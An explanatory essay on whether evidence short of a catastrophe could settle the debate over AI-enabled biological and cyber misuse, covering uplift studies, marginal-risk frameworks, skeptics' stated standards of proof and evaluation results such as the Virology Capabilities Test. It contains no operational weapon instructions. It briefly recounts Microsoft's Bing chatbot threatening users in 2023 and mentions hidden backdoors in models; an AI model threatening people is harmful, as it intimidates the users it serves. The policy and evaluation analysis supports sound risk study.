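# Whether any evidence short of a catastrophe could settle the dispute over AI biological and cyber risk

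## What do the two sides accuse each other of?

Biological and cyber misuse of AI means using AI models to make biological weapons or carry out destructive cyberattacks. The models at issue are mostly large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can explain laboratory procedures and write computer code. Since 2023, lawmakers, companies and researchers have argued over whether the danger justifies restricting these models, for example by requiring safety tests or limiting the release of models for anyone to download.

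Here, a skeptic is someone who thinks present evidence does not justify restricting AI models over biological or cyber misuse. Skeptics may hold any view of AI in general, and some are among its most enthusiastic investors. A proponent of precaution thinks restrictions or safeguards make sense before anyone has demonstrated harm.

Proponents of precaution accuse skeptics of moving the goalposts by replacing a demand for evidence with a harder one because a study has met the first. Skeptics answer that the warnings are unfalsifiable, meaning that no possible observation would count against them.

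### Why the evidence is indirect

The two sides disagree because the event they are arguing about has not happened. *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, an early 2026 article in the AI publication Transformer, reported that no real AI-enabled biological attack had yet occurred. Biological attacks are rare even without AI, and Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that fewer than a couple of dozen have ever occurred. The deadliest in modern US history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people.

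Batalis said that with so few cases, it is hard to know whether lack of knowledge or something else stops people from using biological weapons. If knowledge is the obstacle, a chatbot that supplies it is dangerous, but it changes little if the obstacle is that hardly anyone wants to attack. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in biology and biomedicine, yet attacks remain very rare, which somewhat supports the view that few people want to carry them out. This tells us less about what would happen if those few suddenly acquired the skill.

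Cyberattacks are common, so researchers can study many successes and failures. But the events that worry lawmakers, such as the shutdown of an electric grid or a banking system, are far larger than typical attacks, so past attacks are a poor guide to them.

Researchers therefore measure the risk of catastrophe indirectly. One measure is uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with an AI model than without it. If 10 of 100 novices complete a laboratory procedure with a search engine, and 25 of another 100 complete it with a chatbot, the uplift is 15 percentage points. Another is marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools and information make possible. A chatbot that recites a page from a textbook in every university library adds almost none, even if the page is alarming.

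Experimenters cannot ask volunteers to make a real pathogen, so they use a proxy task, a harmless task that needs some of the same skills, such as growing a harmless virus instead of a lethal one. Much then depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain by doing and that written instructions do not fully convey, such as pipetting exactly 50 microliters of liquid without contaminating it.

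Some of these studies end in a null result, meaning no statistically clear difference between the groups they compare. In early 2026, for example, the nonprofit Active Site reported that novices with a chatbot did not do clearly better at laboratory work than novices with the internet. A null result does not prove that the model makes no difference, because a small study can miss a real effect.

AI companies use capability thresholds to base decisions on such measurements. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's own safety policy requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has one called AI Safety Level 3.

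Every step in the argument from a quiz score or a laboratory trial to mass casualties rests on an assumption, and anyone who dislikes the conclusion can find one to doubt. Such doubt is sometimes sound, and the two accusations concern the cases where it isn't.

### The charge against the skeptics

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT and David Krueger of Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, argued against the skeptics that a very high standard of evidence for regulation leads governments to systematically neglect certain risks. They also argued that industries have long exploited this. Tobacco companies did so around 1965 and fossil fuel companies around 1985, by funding or promoting favorable research, stressing how much remained unknown, and concluding that it was too early to act.

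To show how similar the arguments are, Casper and colleagues set three quotations side by side and ask the reader to guess who said each. A cancer doctor told Congress in 1965, on tobacco, that "we should take no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". Fred Singer wrote in 1990 that the science of climate change was "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". The other is from members of Congress writing about an AI bill in 2024. Casper and colleagues close by quoting S. J. Green, once head of research at British American Tobacco, who later turned against the company's campaign: "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

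Strictly, this charge is that skeptics demand too much evidence, which is different from demanding more after someone has met their original standard. Casper and colleagues borrow a remark from the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway that applies to both charges, that sufficiently determined parties can deny any evidence. If an opponent has that attitude, it hardly matters how much evidence they demand at a given time.

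The other half of their argument is about who produces the evidence. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in early 2023, the company patched the problem and never published a report on it. Lawyers commonly advise firms not to write down the dangers their engineers notice, because the documents may come out in court. A clean record can also mislead, as with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. On this view, a government that waits for evidence without requiring anyone to look for it may wait a very long time.

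People with something to sell have used calls for evidence as cover, but that history does not prove that anyone is doing so now, because an honest person facing a young and uncertain science would say much the same thing. The cases cited are also ones in which the alarm turned out to be right, and a list of false alarms would point the other way. Tobacco is an awkward comparison because by 1965 there were already dead smokers to count. The ozone layer is a better one because, as Oreskes and Conway tell it, scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it, and that prediction led people to look for it.

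The calls for evidence that Casper and colleagues collect mostly grew out of the fight over California's Senate Bill 1047. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) wrote that his bill would require developers to test models that cost more than $100 million to train for the ability to cause catastrophic harm and, if they found that ability, to take reasonable steps to mitigate it. The dangers he named were new pathogens and massive cyberattacks.

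Zoe Lofgren (2024), the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to state senator Wiener on August 7 that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass-casualty harm from advanced models, and that nobody had yet developed the standardized evaluations on which the bill relied. Wiener replied that legislators who wait for completely clear standards will never legislate. After the bill was amended, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to the speaker of the State Assembly that they still saw no evidence to justify such a restrictive law. They preferred federal controls on the physical tools needed to make weapons.

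NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), from an industry coalition, made the demand more bluntly. It called the harms "entirely theoretical" and pointed out that nobody had yet misused such a model to cause a mass-casualty event. Taken as a condition for acting, this would require a catastrophe to happen first.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, and Casper and colleagues quote his insistence that regulation rest on "empirical evidence and science". But his full message gives the skeptics less support than that phrase suggests. Newsom (2024) also called for proactive guardrails and wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action". He objected that the bill picked out models by size and cost, when smaller, specialized ones might prove just as dangerous. He already accepted that California should regulate some models, and wanted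 evidence about which ones.

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, opposed departing from existing regulation until the marginal risks of AI were understood, and he thought discussion of those risks was still largely hypothetical (*Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, 2024). He also cited GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, as a false alarm. Many people had called it too dangerous to release, but far stronger models had since been in use for years with, he wrote, "minimal effects on the threat landscape".

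Casado defines marginal risk as "a new class of risk" that forces a fundamental shift in policy. A model that doubled a novice's chance of growing a pathogen would add marginal risk in the ordinary sense, but it might add none in Casado's, since biological weapons are an old danger. Two people who ask for proof of marginal risk can therefore want different evidence.

In *A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy* (2024), the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors asked that evidence of risk meet "a high evidentiary standard" wherever policymakers pursue "highly committal policy". Casper and colleagues found the paper's proposed milestones too vague for anyone to tell when researchers had reached them, and objected that five of the seventeen had not disclosed ties to industry. Yet the two groups are closer than this exchange suggests. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based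 AI policy* (2025), Bommasani, Arora and colleagues proposed that policymakers respond to expert disagreement by speeding up the production of evidence, which is close to what Casper and colleagues wanted. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) went further on what should count as evidence, listing modeling, simulations and adversarial testing alongside observed harms.

Casper and colleagues warn against treating the people they quote as a single bloc or judging them by quotations taken out of context. Those people disagree about AI discrimination, for example. Lofgren saw ample evidence of it and wanted legislators to address it, while Jacob Helberg said there was no massive evidence of it and called action on it a solution in search of a problem.

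Skeptics as a group can seem to have moved the goalposts even when none of them has changed their mind. This happens if one skeptic asks for a laboratory trial and, after the trial, a different skeptic asks for evidence from a real attack. The accusation is fair only when the same person made both demands.

### The charge against the proponents of precaution

Marc Andreessen made an influential early statement of the opposite accusation in June 2023. Andreessen, Casado's senior colleague and a co-founder of a16z, published a piece on the firm's website that dismissed the people who warn of AI catastrophe as unscientific. *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will 'eat the world'* (Guzman, 2023) described it as a manifesto of nearly 7,000 words. In it, Andreessen asked, "What is the testable hypothesis?" and "What would falsify the hypothesis?" He also asked how anyone could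 tell when the danger zone was near, and complained that the only reply he got was that he could not prove the disaster wouldn't happen.

People now ask those questions about every kind of AI risk claim, but Andreessen asked them only about the claim that AI will decide on its own to kill humanity. He treated misuse differently. He listed five common fears about AI and rejected four, but he fully accepted the fifth, that AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do harm. He opposed restriction as the remedy, arguing that the mathematics and code are already everywhere and that stopping their spread would take a totalitarian degree of control. He also argued that making a bioweapon is already a crime and that AI can help the defenders.

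Andreessen therefore makes no evidential demand about biological and cyber misuse, meaning he names no finding that would have to exist before he accepted a given restriction. A study showing large uplift would confirm something he already grants and would not answer his objection. Casado, by contrast, says better evidence would matter. A proponent of precaution who brings another laboratory trial to a skeptic like Andreessen is wasting their effort.

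The challenge itself does apply to misuse. A trial can contradict the claim that a particular model helps novices with a particular task, but it is much harder to test the claim that some later model might one day help somebody. People who warn about AI often slide from the first claim to the second.

Each side also questions the other's motives. Andreessen suspected that some who warn of danger are paid to, or stand to gain from rules that shut out competitors. Casper and colleagues see the AI industry's influence in the calls for more proof. Either side may be right about particular people, but that doesn't help much in judging an objection to a study, because whether the objection is sound doesn't depend on who pays the person making it.

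### Telling a correction from a moved goalpost

People raise their standards of proof for good reasons as well as bad ones. Someone may notice a real flaw in a trial only after it ends, and it is fair to point it out. Three questions, which come from neither camp, help to tell the good reasons from the bad on both sides.

1. Had the person declared the earlier test sufficient beforehand?
2. Would they have raised the flaw they now find in it if the result had gone the other way?
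3. Has the claim changed, or the cost of the action that someone proposes on the strength of it?

In January an invented columnist called Ruth writes that quiz scores prove nothing about biological weapons. She says she will support a law that makes companies test their models before release if novices do better in a real laboratory with a chatbot than with a search engine. In September researchers publish a trial in which 200 novices attempted a harmless laboratory procedure. Of the 100 with a chatbot, 30 completed it, compared with 15 of the 100 without one. Ruth replies that the volunteers were university students, who are nothing like terrorists, and that she still opposes the law.

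Ruth has moved the goalposts. In January she named both the finding and the law it would persuade her to support, so she had declared the test sufficient. The law and the claim about chatbots and novices have not changed since, but she now asks for more evidence. That request would have been consistent with her earlier position if she had written in January that a laboratory trial was only the first thing she would need. Her record also suggests that she would not have raised the flaw if the trial had found no effect. In the spring she cited a null result from an earlier trial, also with university students, as a sign that the fears were overblown.

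If, after the trial, its supporters dropped the testing law and called for a ban on publishing any model this capable for free download, Ruth could fairly ask for stronger evidence before supporting the ban. The ban would burden researchers and small companies far more than a testing rule, and she never promised to accept it. She would still be obliged to support the testing law. Casper and colleagues similarly accept that limited scientific understanding can justify postponing rules on what developers may do with their systems, but they consider it a reason to adopt rules that only require developers to document and report.

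Suppose instead that the trial had found no difference, 15 and 15. Daniel, who had been warning about chatbots and had promised to accept the result, objects that the model was a year old and newer ones are better. He would not have made that objection to a positive result. But this counts against him less than it seems to, because if an old model helps novices, a newer one probably does too, whereas an old model's failure to help is little evidence about newer ones. Asking whether someone would have raised the same objection to the opposite result works well for a flaw like Ruth's, which weakens any result equally, but badly for one like Daniel's. Daniel's promise does count against him, because he made no exception for the model's age. He has also shifted his claim from the model in the trial to later ones, which is fair if he admits it and names the result on a newer model that would change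 his mind.

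## What findings have skeptics said would change their minds?

Ruth, the invented columnist, named a trial and a law in January, so anyone could hold her to them in September. Several real skeptics have described the kind of evidence they want, but few have described a study that could supply it, and almost none have said which restriction they would accept if the study went against them.

### Better than a search engine

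In *Propaganda or Science* (2023), a blogger who writes as 1a3orn checked every source on biological weapons cited in a policy paper from the Center for the Governance of AI, a research institute. The paper argued that some highly capable models may be too dangerous to release openly, in a form anyone can download and alter, partly because of biological weapons. A number of AI researchers shared the post, Semafor reported that November in *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*.

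1a3orn wrote that a case for banning open models must meet at least two conditions. Under the "Principle of Substitution", the models must provide information that people can't easily get from the internet, textbooks or videos. Under the "Blocker Principle", the lack of that information must be a serious obstacle to making a weapon. For example, the main obstacle to building an atomic bomb is probably getting refined uranium, so governments can control uranium without restricting physics textbooks.

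A surprising number of the citations led back to one experiment at MIT. Three groups of students without graduate training in science used chatbots to find out how someone might cause a pandemic, and the chatbots suggested four candidate pathogens and ways to obtain them. No group tried the same task with only a search engine, so the experiment could not show whether the chatbots helped. A second study, in which participants questioned a version of Meta's open model Llama 2 with its safeguards removed, also lacked a comparison group. 1a3orn gave some weight to Anthropic's statement that models might soon help attackers, but objected that nobody outside the company could see the data behind it.

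This demand is fair and easy to check, since any researcher can add a group that has only the internet. But 1a3orn called the two principles a minimum and argued that a government would still have to weigh the danger against the good that open models do. If they sped up cures for several cancers, even a hundred attacks like the anthrax letters of 2001 "could easily be worth it". A trial that met both principles would therefore not commit 1a3orn to any restriction. One reader replied that the anthrax letters are the wrong comparison, because the fear is of something at least as bad as Covid. A trial with novices would not settle that disagreement, which is about the size of the worst case. Another reader pointed to a footnote saying that the paper did not claim existing models were already too risky.

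Another reader, who favors open models, said they would reconsider their view if evidence showed that AI helps more with bioweapons than with other work. This reader thought that "AI isn't useful for making bioweapons" would eventually become a losing argument, because AI is becoming useful for nearly everything, but that electric lighting and paper also help people who make weapons, and nobody wants to ban them. However, a chatbot that doubled everyone's output, including that of weapon makers, would not meet this test, and there might still be more weapons. Someone else suggested asking whether AI helps attackers more than defenders.

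In February 2024 a group of 25 researchers turned the demand for a comparison into a procedure. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed measuring an open model's marginal risk against closed models or older technologies such as web search. Their method has six steps, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, gives in this order:

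1. Specify the threat: who would misuse the model, and how.
2. Analyze the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Analyze the defenses that already exist.
4. Present evidence or analysis of the marginal risk.
5. Analyze how hard it would be to defend against that added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

For example, a criminal might use an open model to find flaws in a company's software. Criminals already have automated tools for this (step 2), and companies already use similar tools to find and repair flaws in their own code (step 3). Step 4 requires evidence of how many more flaws the criminal finds with the model than with the older tools. Defense is fairly easy if the company can use the same model to find the flaws first (step 5), assuming it repairs them quickly (step 6). Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of automated flaw-finding to be low, based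 on evidence from earlier waves of digital technology.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" surveyed seven kinds of misuse, including biological weapons and cyberattacks, and found that past studies did not clearly assess the marginal risk in most of them. The paper explained that the studies had caused so much argument because each covered only some of the steps of a risk assessment, and not the same ones.

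The procedure specifies what to measure but not how large a result would justify a restriction. Two people could complete all six steps, agree that a model raises novices' success by 15 percentage points, and still disagree about releasing it. The result also depends on the baseline. If a closed chatbot already gives novices those 15 points, an open model of equal ability adds 15 points compared with web search and none compared with the chatbot. The baseline can also rise over time. If each year's model adds 5 points to the last, no single release looks alarming, but after six years novices are 30 points better off than they were with a search engine. Kapoor and colleagues expected the risk to change as models and defenses change, so they did not promise that a low result would stay low.

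### The rest of the path to an attack

1a3orn illustrated the Blocker Principle with percentages. If missing knowledge makes up 0.1 percent of the difficulty of building a weapon and other things make up the rest, a chatbot can remove only that 0.1 percent. This works if difficulty means total effort, but less well if an attacker has to get through several stages and most fail somewhere along the way. Suppose 1 in 100 would-be attackers gets past the knowledge stage and 1 in 1,000 of those gets past everything else, so that 1 in 100,000 succeeds. A chatbot that got everyone past the knowledge stage would raise that to 1 in 1,000, a hundredfold increase, even though the other stages stayed as hard as before. If 9 in 10 already had the knowledge, the same chatbot would hardly change the total. Its effect therefore depends on how many people fail at the stage where it helps.

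In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, December 2024), thirteen researchers, including Kapoor and Bommasani, asked for evidence on every stage of a biological attack. The paper describes an attacker who starts with a malicious intention, develops a biological idea, obtains data such as a pathogen's genome, and then has to produce a living organism, grow it, test it and release it. By then, researchers had run some of the comparisons that 1a3orn found missing. RAND had randomly assigned 45 people to plan an attack with or without a chatbot, and OpenAI had run a similar test with 100 people. Neither found a statistically significant difference. But these studies covered only information and planning, which are early stages, and Peppin and colleagues knew of no experiment that connected better information to success at the later ones.

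They asked researchers to analyze the whole chain, including access to materials, skills and laboratories, and to pay more attention to models built or trained for biology than to general chatbots. They also asked for tests with clear controls and "high-ecological validity", meaning that the test conditions resemble the real ones. They said policy should aim for better threat models and tests of this kind, and should not mandate assessments that lack rigor. For specialized biological tools, they also proposed testing how well a model trained on data up to a certain date solves biology problems that go beyond that data.

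Peppin and colleagues asked only for analysis of the whole chain, which doesn't require anyone to carry out an attack. Researchers can analyze it stage by stage, using experiments for the stages they can safely test and history for the rest. But Peppin and colleagues did not say what result would count as alarming. They open their conclusion with Carl Sagan's "Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" but do not say how much evidence that is.

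They also wrote that dismissing the possibility that AI adds to biological risk "would be irresponsible". Stephen Casper, one of the thirteen, later called for documentation and reporting requirements for companies, which would help supply the evidence the group found missing.

Six months later, Ho and Berg (2025) of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, asked which objections the companies' own tests had not answered. Their review of eight companies, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, found that models had reached near-perfect scores on most of the published multiple-choice tests, but that those scores were hard to interpret. A model that does badly probably adds little risk, but one that does well may or may not add much.

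Ho and Berg identified two objections from the strongest skeptics. The first is that a written test can't measure the manual part of tacit knowledge. The second is that making synthetic viruses requires a laboratory, which is expensive to equip and hard to acquire unnoticed. Ho and Berg thought both objections had some merit but might be overstated, because expert virologists do not seem to rank manual skill far above other obstacles and quite a lot of people already have access to a suitable laboratory. Still, they concluded that answering these skeptics would probably take uplift studies in a real laboratory.

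Ho and Berg doubted that even those trials would end the argument. A trial might overestimate the danger if its task is too simple or if it gives volunteers equipment that an attacker would struggle to get. It might underestimate the danger because real attackers have more time and determination. Such trials are also hard to run regularly, so Ho and Berg thought the skeptics' bar was very high and "possibly too high".

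Outsiders must also be able to interpret a result for it to persuade a skeptic. Ho and Berg gave an example from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4. In its trial of bioweapons planning, people with only the internet scored 25 percent, and Anthropic set the threshold for "significant additional risk" at five times that score, or 125 percent. Because the company had not published the scoring scale, outsiders could not tell whether such a score was possible. Companies also have a reason to play down dangers that would slow their releases, so Ho and Berg suggested that readers might put more trust in tests by outside bodies.

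Ho and Berg are not skeptics in the sense used here, because they thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards to that model as a precaution. They believed skeptics would need to see a physical trial, but no skeptic had promised to accept one.

### A break with earlier technology

In a 2024 interview for the Cognitive Revolution podcast, *AI Safety Regulations*, Martin Casado said that people who want special rules for AI should "demonstrate" that it is "paradigmatically different" from earlier software. Otherwise, he said, they should regulate it through the process that has governed other software for decades.

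Casado compared AI with the early internet. Worms, programs that spread by themselves from one computer to another, were impossible before computers were connected, and the Morris worm did real damage. Computers in hospitals went down. The country that relied most on the internet became the most vulnerable, which changed American defense doctrine. Casado said that AI had produced nothing comparable. To match those examples, a finding would have to show a kind of attack, observed in practice, that no one could carry out without AI.

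Casado's condition is at least clear enough to argue about. But he also said that even after the worms and the change in doctrine, the country chose to regulate applications and industries and leave the underlying technology alone, and he thought this was the right choice. So if AI produced an equivalent of the Morris worm, he could agree that his condition had been met and still oppose restrictions on models, citing the internet as precedent.

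Casado's host, Nathan Labenz, suggested that AI might already be different because developers don't know what a model can do until they have trained it. Casado answered that nobody had understood the consequences of the internet either. When Labenz raised hidden backdoors in models, Casado asked what a model could do that an ordinary program couldn't. He did agree that a company selling an AI agent that makes phone calls should ensure it refuses flagrantly criminal requests, and he opposed models built on purpose for something illegal. He also offered a $1 bet with a date attached, but it was about whether one company would dominate the market for models, not about danger.

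His December 2024 article again set the condition in terms of marginal risk, without specifying a test. Perault, Ramaswamy and Casado (2026) returned to the subject in *To Regulate AI Effectively, Focus on How It’s Used*, a January 2026 podcast from his firm. a16z's *How Should AI Be Regulated* states the principle they discussed, that any new law should rest on evidence and clearly define marginal risks, but it doesn't specify a test either.

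Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who worked on the marginal-risk framework, also compare AI with an earlier technology, electricity, in their essay AI as Normal Technology. They object to being called AI skeptics because they expect AI to have profound effects. They argue that a long chain of causes separates a new ability in the laboratory from any effect on society, and that many of the obstacles along it, such as institutions and laws, lie outside the AI system. In a guide to the essay, published after the release of GPT-5 in 2025, they said that a breakthrough in what models can do therefore shouldn't count against their view, nor should a disappointing model count for it.

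They did describe a development that would challenge their view. They run HAL, a project that measures how well AI agents perform, and planned to turn it into an early-warning system that identifies when agents cross capability thresholds for "transformative real-world impacts" in various fields. They called crossing these thresholds necessary but not always sufficient for such impacts, and wrote that it would "much more acutely stress" their theses about the obstacles to both benefits and risks. If agents crossed the threshold in some field and the obstacles then failed to slow the effects, their theory would be in doubt. They also thought that if they were wrong, they were more likely to be wholly wrong than slightly wrong.

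They did not say in the guide what the thresholds would be, or whether any would concern biology or cyberattacks. Elsewhere they predicted more specifically that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Results can contradict those predictions, but they would do little to settle the question of weapons.

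Narayanan and Kapoor were also preparing a joint statement with some of their strongest opponents, who had written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. Nicholas Carlini organized the effort. The statement was to set out where the two groups agree, not to propose a test that both would accept. But Narayanan and Kapoor had joined separate efforts to identify the key differences between the two worldviews and to agree on indicators that might help decide between them.

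### A trial from start to finish

Luca Righetti, who takes the risk seriously, has given the most detailed description of a finding that ought to change minds. In his August 2024 essay for the blog Planned Obsolescence, the head of an AI company keeps giving a model harder tests and never learns whether the model is dangerous.

When a model scores in the top 1 percent on Biology Olympiad questions, critics reply that anyone could have looked up the answers. Experts then write questions that a search engine can't answer, as the UK's AI Safety Institute did, and leading models do as well as doctoral students who had an hour per question and could search online. Critics reply that these questions still test knowledge, while laboratory work requires adapting a procedure to a particular laboratory.

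The next test therefore asks the model to work out why a procedure failed. When the research organization FutureHouse tried this, models did far worse than researchers with doctorates, although, as Righetti noted, the people could use tools and the models could not. If a later model passed, critics could say that a beginner wouldn't know what to ask it, or would lack the hands to follow its advice. That leads to a trial in a real laboratory, comparing beginners who have AI with beginners who have only the internet. Righetti thought that some experts would be alarmed by a positive result, or would have been alarmed several tests earlier. Others could still raise three credible objections:

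- The task may have been too easy, because a virus that causes a mild cold is simpler to make than a deadly one.
- Terrorists mostly have no access to a professional laboratory, and a garage would bring problems that the volunteers never faced.
- Biology is only part of an attack, which also takes planning and materials.

Righetti saw a "weird one-directionality" in tests of whether AI models are dangerous. A model that fails a test is probably safe, but when a model passes, nobody knows whether it is dangerous, so the companies write a harder test. He saw the same pattern in cybersecurity. When Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, moved to a newer model with better tools, the score on one type of flaw rose from 2 to 71 percent, and the team concluded that it needed harder and more realistic benchmarks. Righetti feared that models might match experts on every existing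 test by 2025 or 2026 while decision-makers still found the evidence too weak to justify costly measures, such as locking down a model or pausing development.

Righetti proposed working backward from a test that would justify those costs. In a large randomized trial, non-experts would try to make a fairly harmless virus from start to finish. Half would have AI as a mentor and half only the internet. Each would get $50,000, three months and a secure laboratory fitted out like a garage. They would have to find and adapt the procedure, buy the equipment, get past suppliers' customer checks, and learn the manual skills. Anyone who succeeded would receive a large payment. He could imagine experts and decision-makers agreeing that a model that passed posed "massive risks", and that companies should then bear massive costs to control them.

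This answers the objection about professional laboratories and much of the one about materials. But the volunteers would not plan or carry out an attack, and the virus would still be mild, so a critic could again say the task was too easy. Righetti's safety changes would make the test even less like a real attack. He suggested using a defective virus that could cause only treatable symptoms, having an expert supervise, and giving the most dangerous steps to a trusted team working with the police.

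He raised further doubts himself, asking who counts as a non-expert, which virus they should make, and whether success by 5 percent of people would be enough to justify drastic action or it would take 50 percent. He thought that several levels of test, for different levels of danger, would be more accurate than one. He also noted that OpenAI had treated a score of 8 out of 10 on written tasks as a sign of concern, and that its researchers admitted the number was fairly arbitrary.

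The choice between 5 and 50 percent also affects what a trial can detect. With 100 volunteers in each group, the volunteers' budgets alone would total $10 million. If 50 people succeeded with AI and none without, chance could not plausibly explain the gap. If 5 succeeded with AI and none without, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur about 6 percent of the time if AI made no difference, according to Fisher's exact test. Researchers usually require less than 5 percent, so they would report a null result, even though 1 beginner in 20 might now be able to do something that none could do before.

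Replies from two readers show other ways a result could mislead. One, who had learned to pipette as a high-school intern, thought the lack of manual skill was a weak defense. Many people with laboratory experience could teach a beginner, perhaps believing it was for a job-training program, so volunteers working alone would do worse than a real attacker with a tutor. Another reader asked what would follow if both groups did well. The reply was that this would be bad news about biological weapons, but that safeguards on AI would do little to help.

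Righetti ended by asking people to agree in advance on tests hard and realistic enough to justify action. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) addressed the related problem of converting capability test results into estimates of risk.

### Skeptics who named no finding

Some well-informed skeptics haven't named any finding that would change their minds. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) called the anticipated risk "hypothetical". They argued that living organisms behave unpredictably, so making a weapon from them takes long trial and error, and that the skill to handle pathogens is a greater barrier than getting hold of them. If making biological weapons were simple, they wrote, more states and terrorist groups would have succeeded. Evidence that AI shortens the trial and error should presumably matter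 to them, but they didn't say so. They asked for a more structured assessment of AI by governments, independent experts or a scientific body under the Biological Weapons Convention.

*Anonymous answers*, published by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, collects the views of a dozen biosecurity experts. One said ChatGPT posed no threat at all and called fears about language models "hyperbolic sci-fi stories", but worried about AI tools that design biological sequences and wanted the federal government to build better screening of DNA orders immediately. Another, who had heard for 20 years that each new technology would make everyone a bioterrorist, found the discussion "a little too alarmist" but thought some of the AI tools were potentially very powerful. A third doubted that AI mattered as much in biology as elsewhere, but said time could easily prove this wrong.

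It would be unfair to call these skeptics evasive for not naming a finding. The interviewers asked the experts whether AI had changed their priorities, not what would change their minds. Lentzos and colleagues wrote about AI as it existed in 2024 and asked for more study, so they had no particular restriction to attach a condition to. But because these skeptics named no finding, they made no commitment that anyone could show they had broken.

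### The named findings side by side

In the table, a finding is specific enough to check if two people who disagree about AI could look at the same result and agree on whether it matches the finding.

| Who | When | Finding named | Specific enough to check? | Said what they would then support? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a3orn, in *Propaganda or Science* | 2023 | Models give information that is hard to get elsewhere, and lack of it is a real obstacle to making weapons | The first part, yes; the second, only roughly | No; benefits would still have to be weighed |
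| A reader replying to 1a3orn | 2023 | AI helps more with bioweapons than with other work | Partly; no measure given | Would reconsider support for open models |
| Kapoor and colleagues | February 2024 | Marginal risk, shown through six steps | The steps, yes; no level of risk given | No |
| Casado, on Cognitive Revolution | 2024 | AI is different in kind from earlier software, as internet worms were | Partly; people can dispute what counts as different | Only that a discussion of new rules might then be warranted |
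| Righetti, on Planned Obsolescence (not a skeptic) | August 2024 | Beginners with AI make a harmless virus from start to finish, in a trial against beginners with only the internet | Yes, except for the success rate | Yes; costly measures by companies |
| Lentzos and colleagues | September 2024 | None; asked for structured assessment | No | No |
| Peppin and colleagues | December 2024 | Added risk across the whole chain, from realistic tests with controls | Partly; no level of risk given | Only proportionate efforts in general |
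| Ho and Berg (not skeptics) | June 2025 | Uplift in physical laboratory trials | Yes, but they doubted it would settle the matter | They already supported precautions |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, AI as Normal Technology | 2025 | AI agents cross capability thresholds for real-world impact | Not until they publish the thresholds | No |
| Experts interviewed by 80,000 Hours | Undated | None from those who dismissed the chatbot threat | No | Not asked |

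## Did demands rise as biological results came in?

In 2023 the blogger 1a3orn complained that studies of chatbots and biological weapons had no comparison group using only the internet. OpenAI and the policy research institute RAND published such comparisons in early 2024, before most of the other demands in the table were published.

Neither RAND's study nor OpenAI's found a statistically significant gain from AI. RAND had experts judge whether 45 volunteers' attack plans could work, and even the plans written with a chatbot had flaws that made success extremely unlikely. OpenAI gave written tasks to 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, let half of each group use its GPT-4 model, and marked the answers out of 10. With GPT-4, accuracy scores were 0.88 points higher among the biologists and 0.25 points higher among the students. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026),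 a review of the field, describes the effect as "at most a mild, non-significant uplift".

Someone worried about the risk could object that RAND's volunteers used public chatbots, which sometimes refused to answer, so the study measured the companies' safeguards along with the models' knowledge. OpenAI avoided this problem by supplying a research version that refused less often. Peppin and colleagues, who doubted the alarm, objected in December 2024 that planning is only an early stage of an attack. They discounted the null results even though those results suited their argument, so they would probably have raised the same flaw against a positive result.

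### A written test that virologists mostly fail

In April 2025 SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies pandemic risk, published the Virology Capabilities Test. Its 322 questions describe virology experiments, often with a photograph, and many ask what went wrong. Richard Moulange, who works on AI and biosecurity policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, said in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours that a question may offer about ten answers, of which one to five are right. He said a candidate must identify all the right ones to get the mark.

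The SecureBio team tested virologists only in areas where they called themselves experts, and let them use the internet. The virologists scored 22.1 percent, according to *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of AI models in science. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 percent and outperformed 94 percent of the virologists. Moulange added that even the best teams of experts reached only about 40 percent.

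This result weakened an early skeptical argument that chatbots only repeat what anyone can find with a search engine, because the virologists had search engines and still got most of the questions wrong. Skeptics who relied on that argument alone should have conceded something.

Skeptics replied that a written test is not laboratory work. Two months later, Ho and Berg attributed this objection to the strongest skeptics, and even AI developers accept it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes an AI model released that year, includes the caveat that the test does not directly assess whether anyone could carry out the experiment or how much a model's help would improve their results.

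But this objection predates the test, so skeptics did not invent it to get around the test. Righetti attributed it to critics in August 2024, and both Lentzos and colleagues and Peppin and colleagues made versions of it before the end of that year. The idea is older still. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) cites *Barriers to Bioweapons*, a Cornell University Press book published years before ChatGPT, on the "tricks of the trade" that difficult experiments require.

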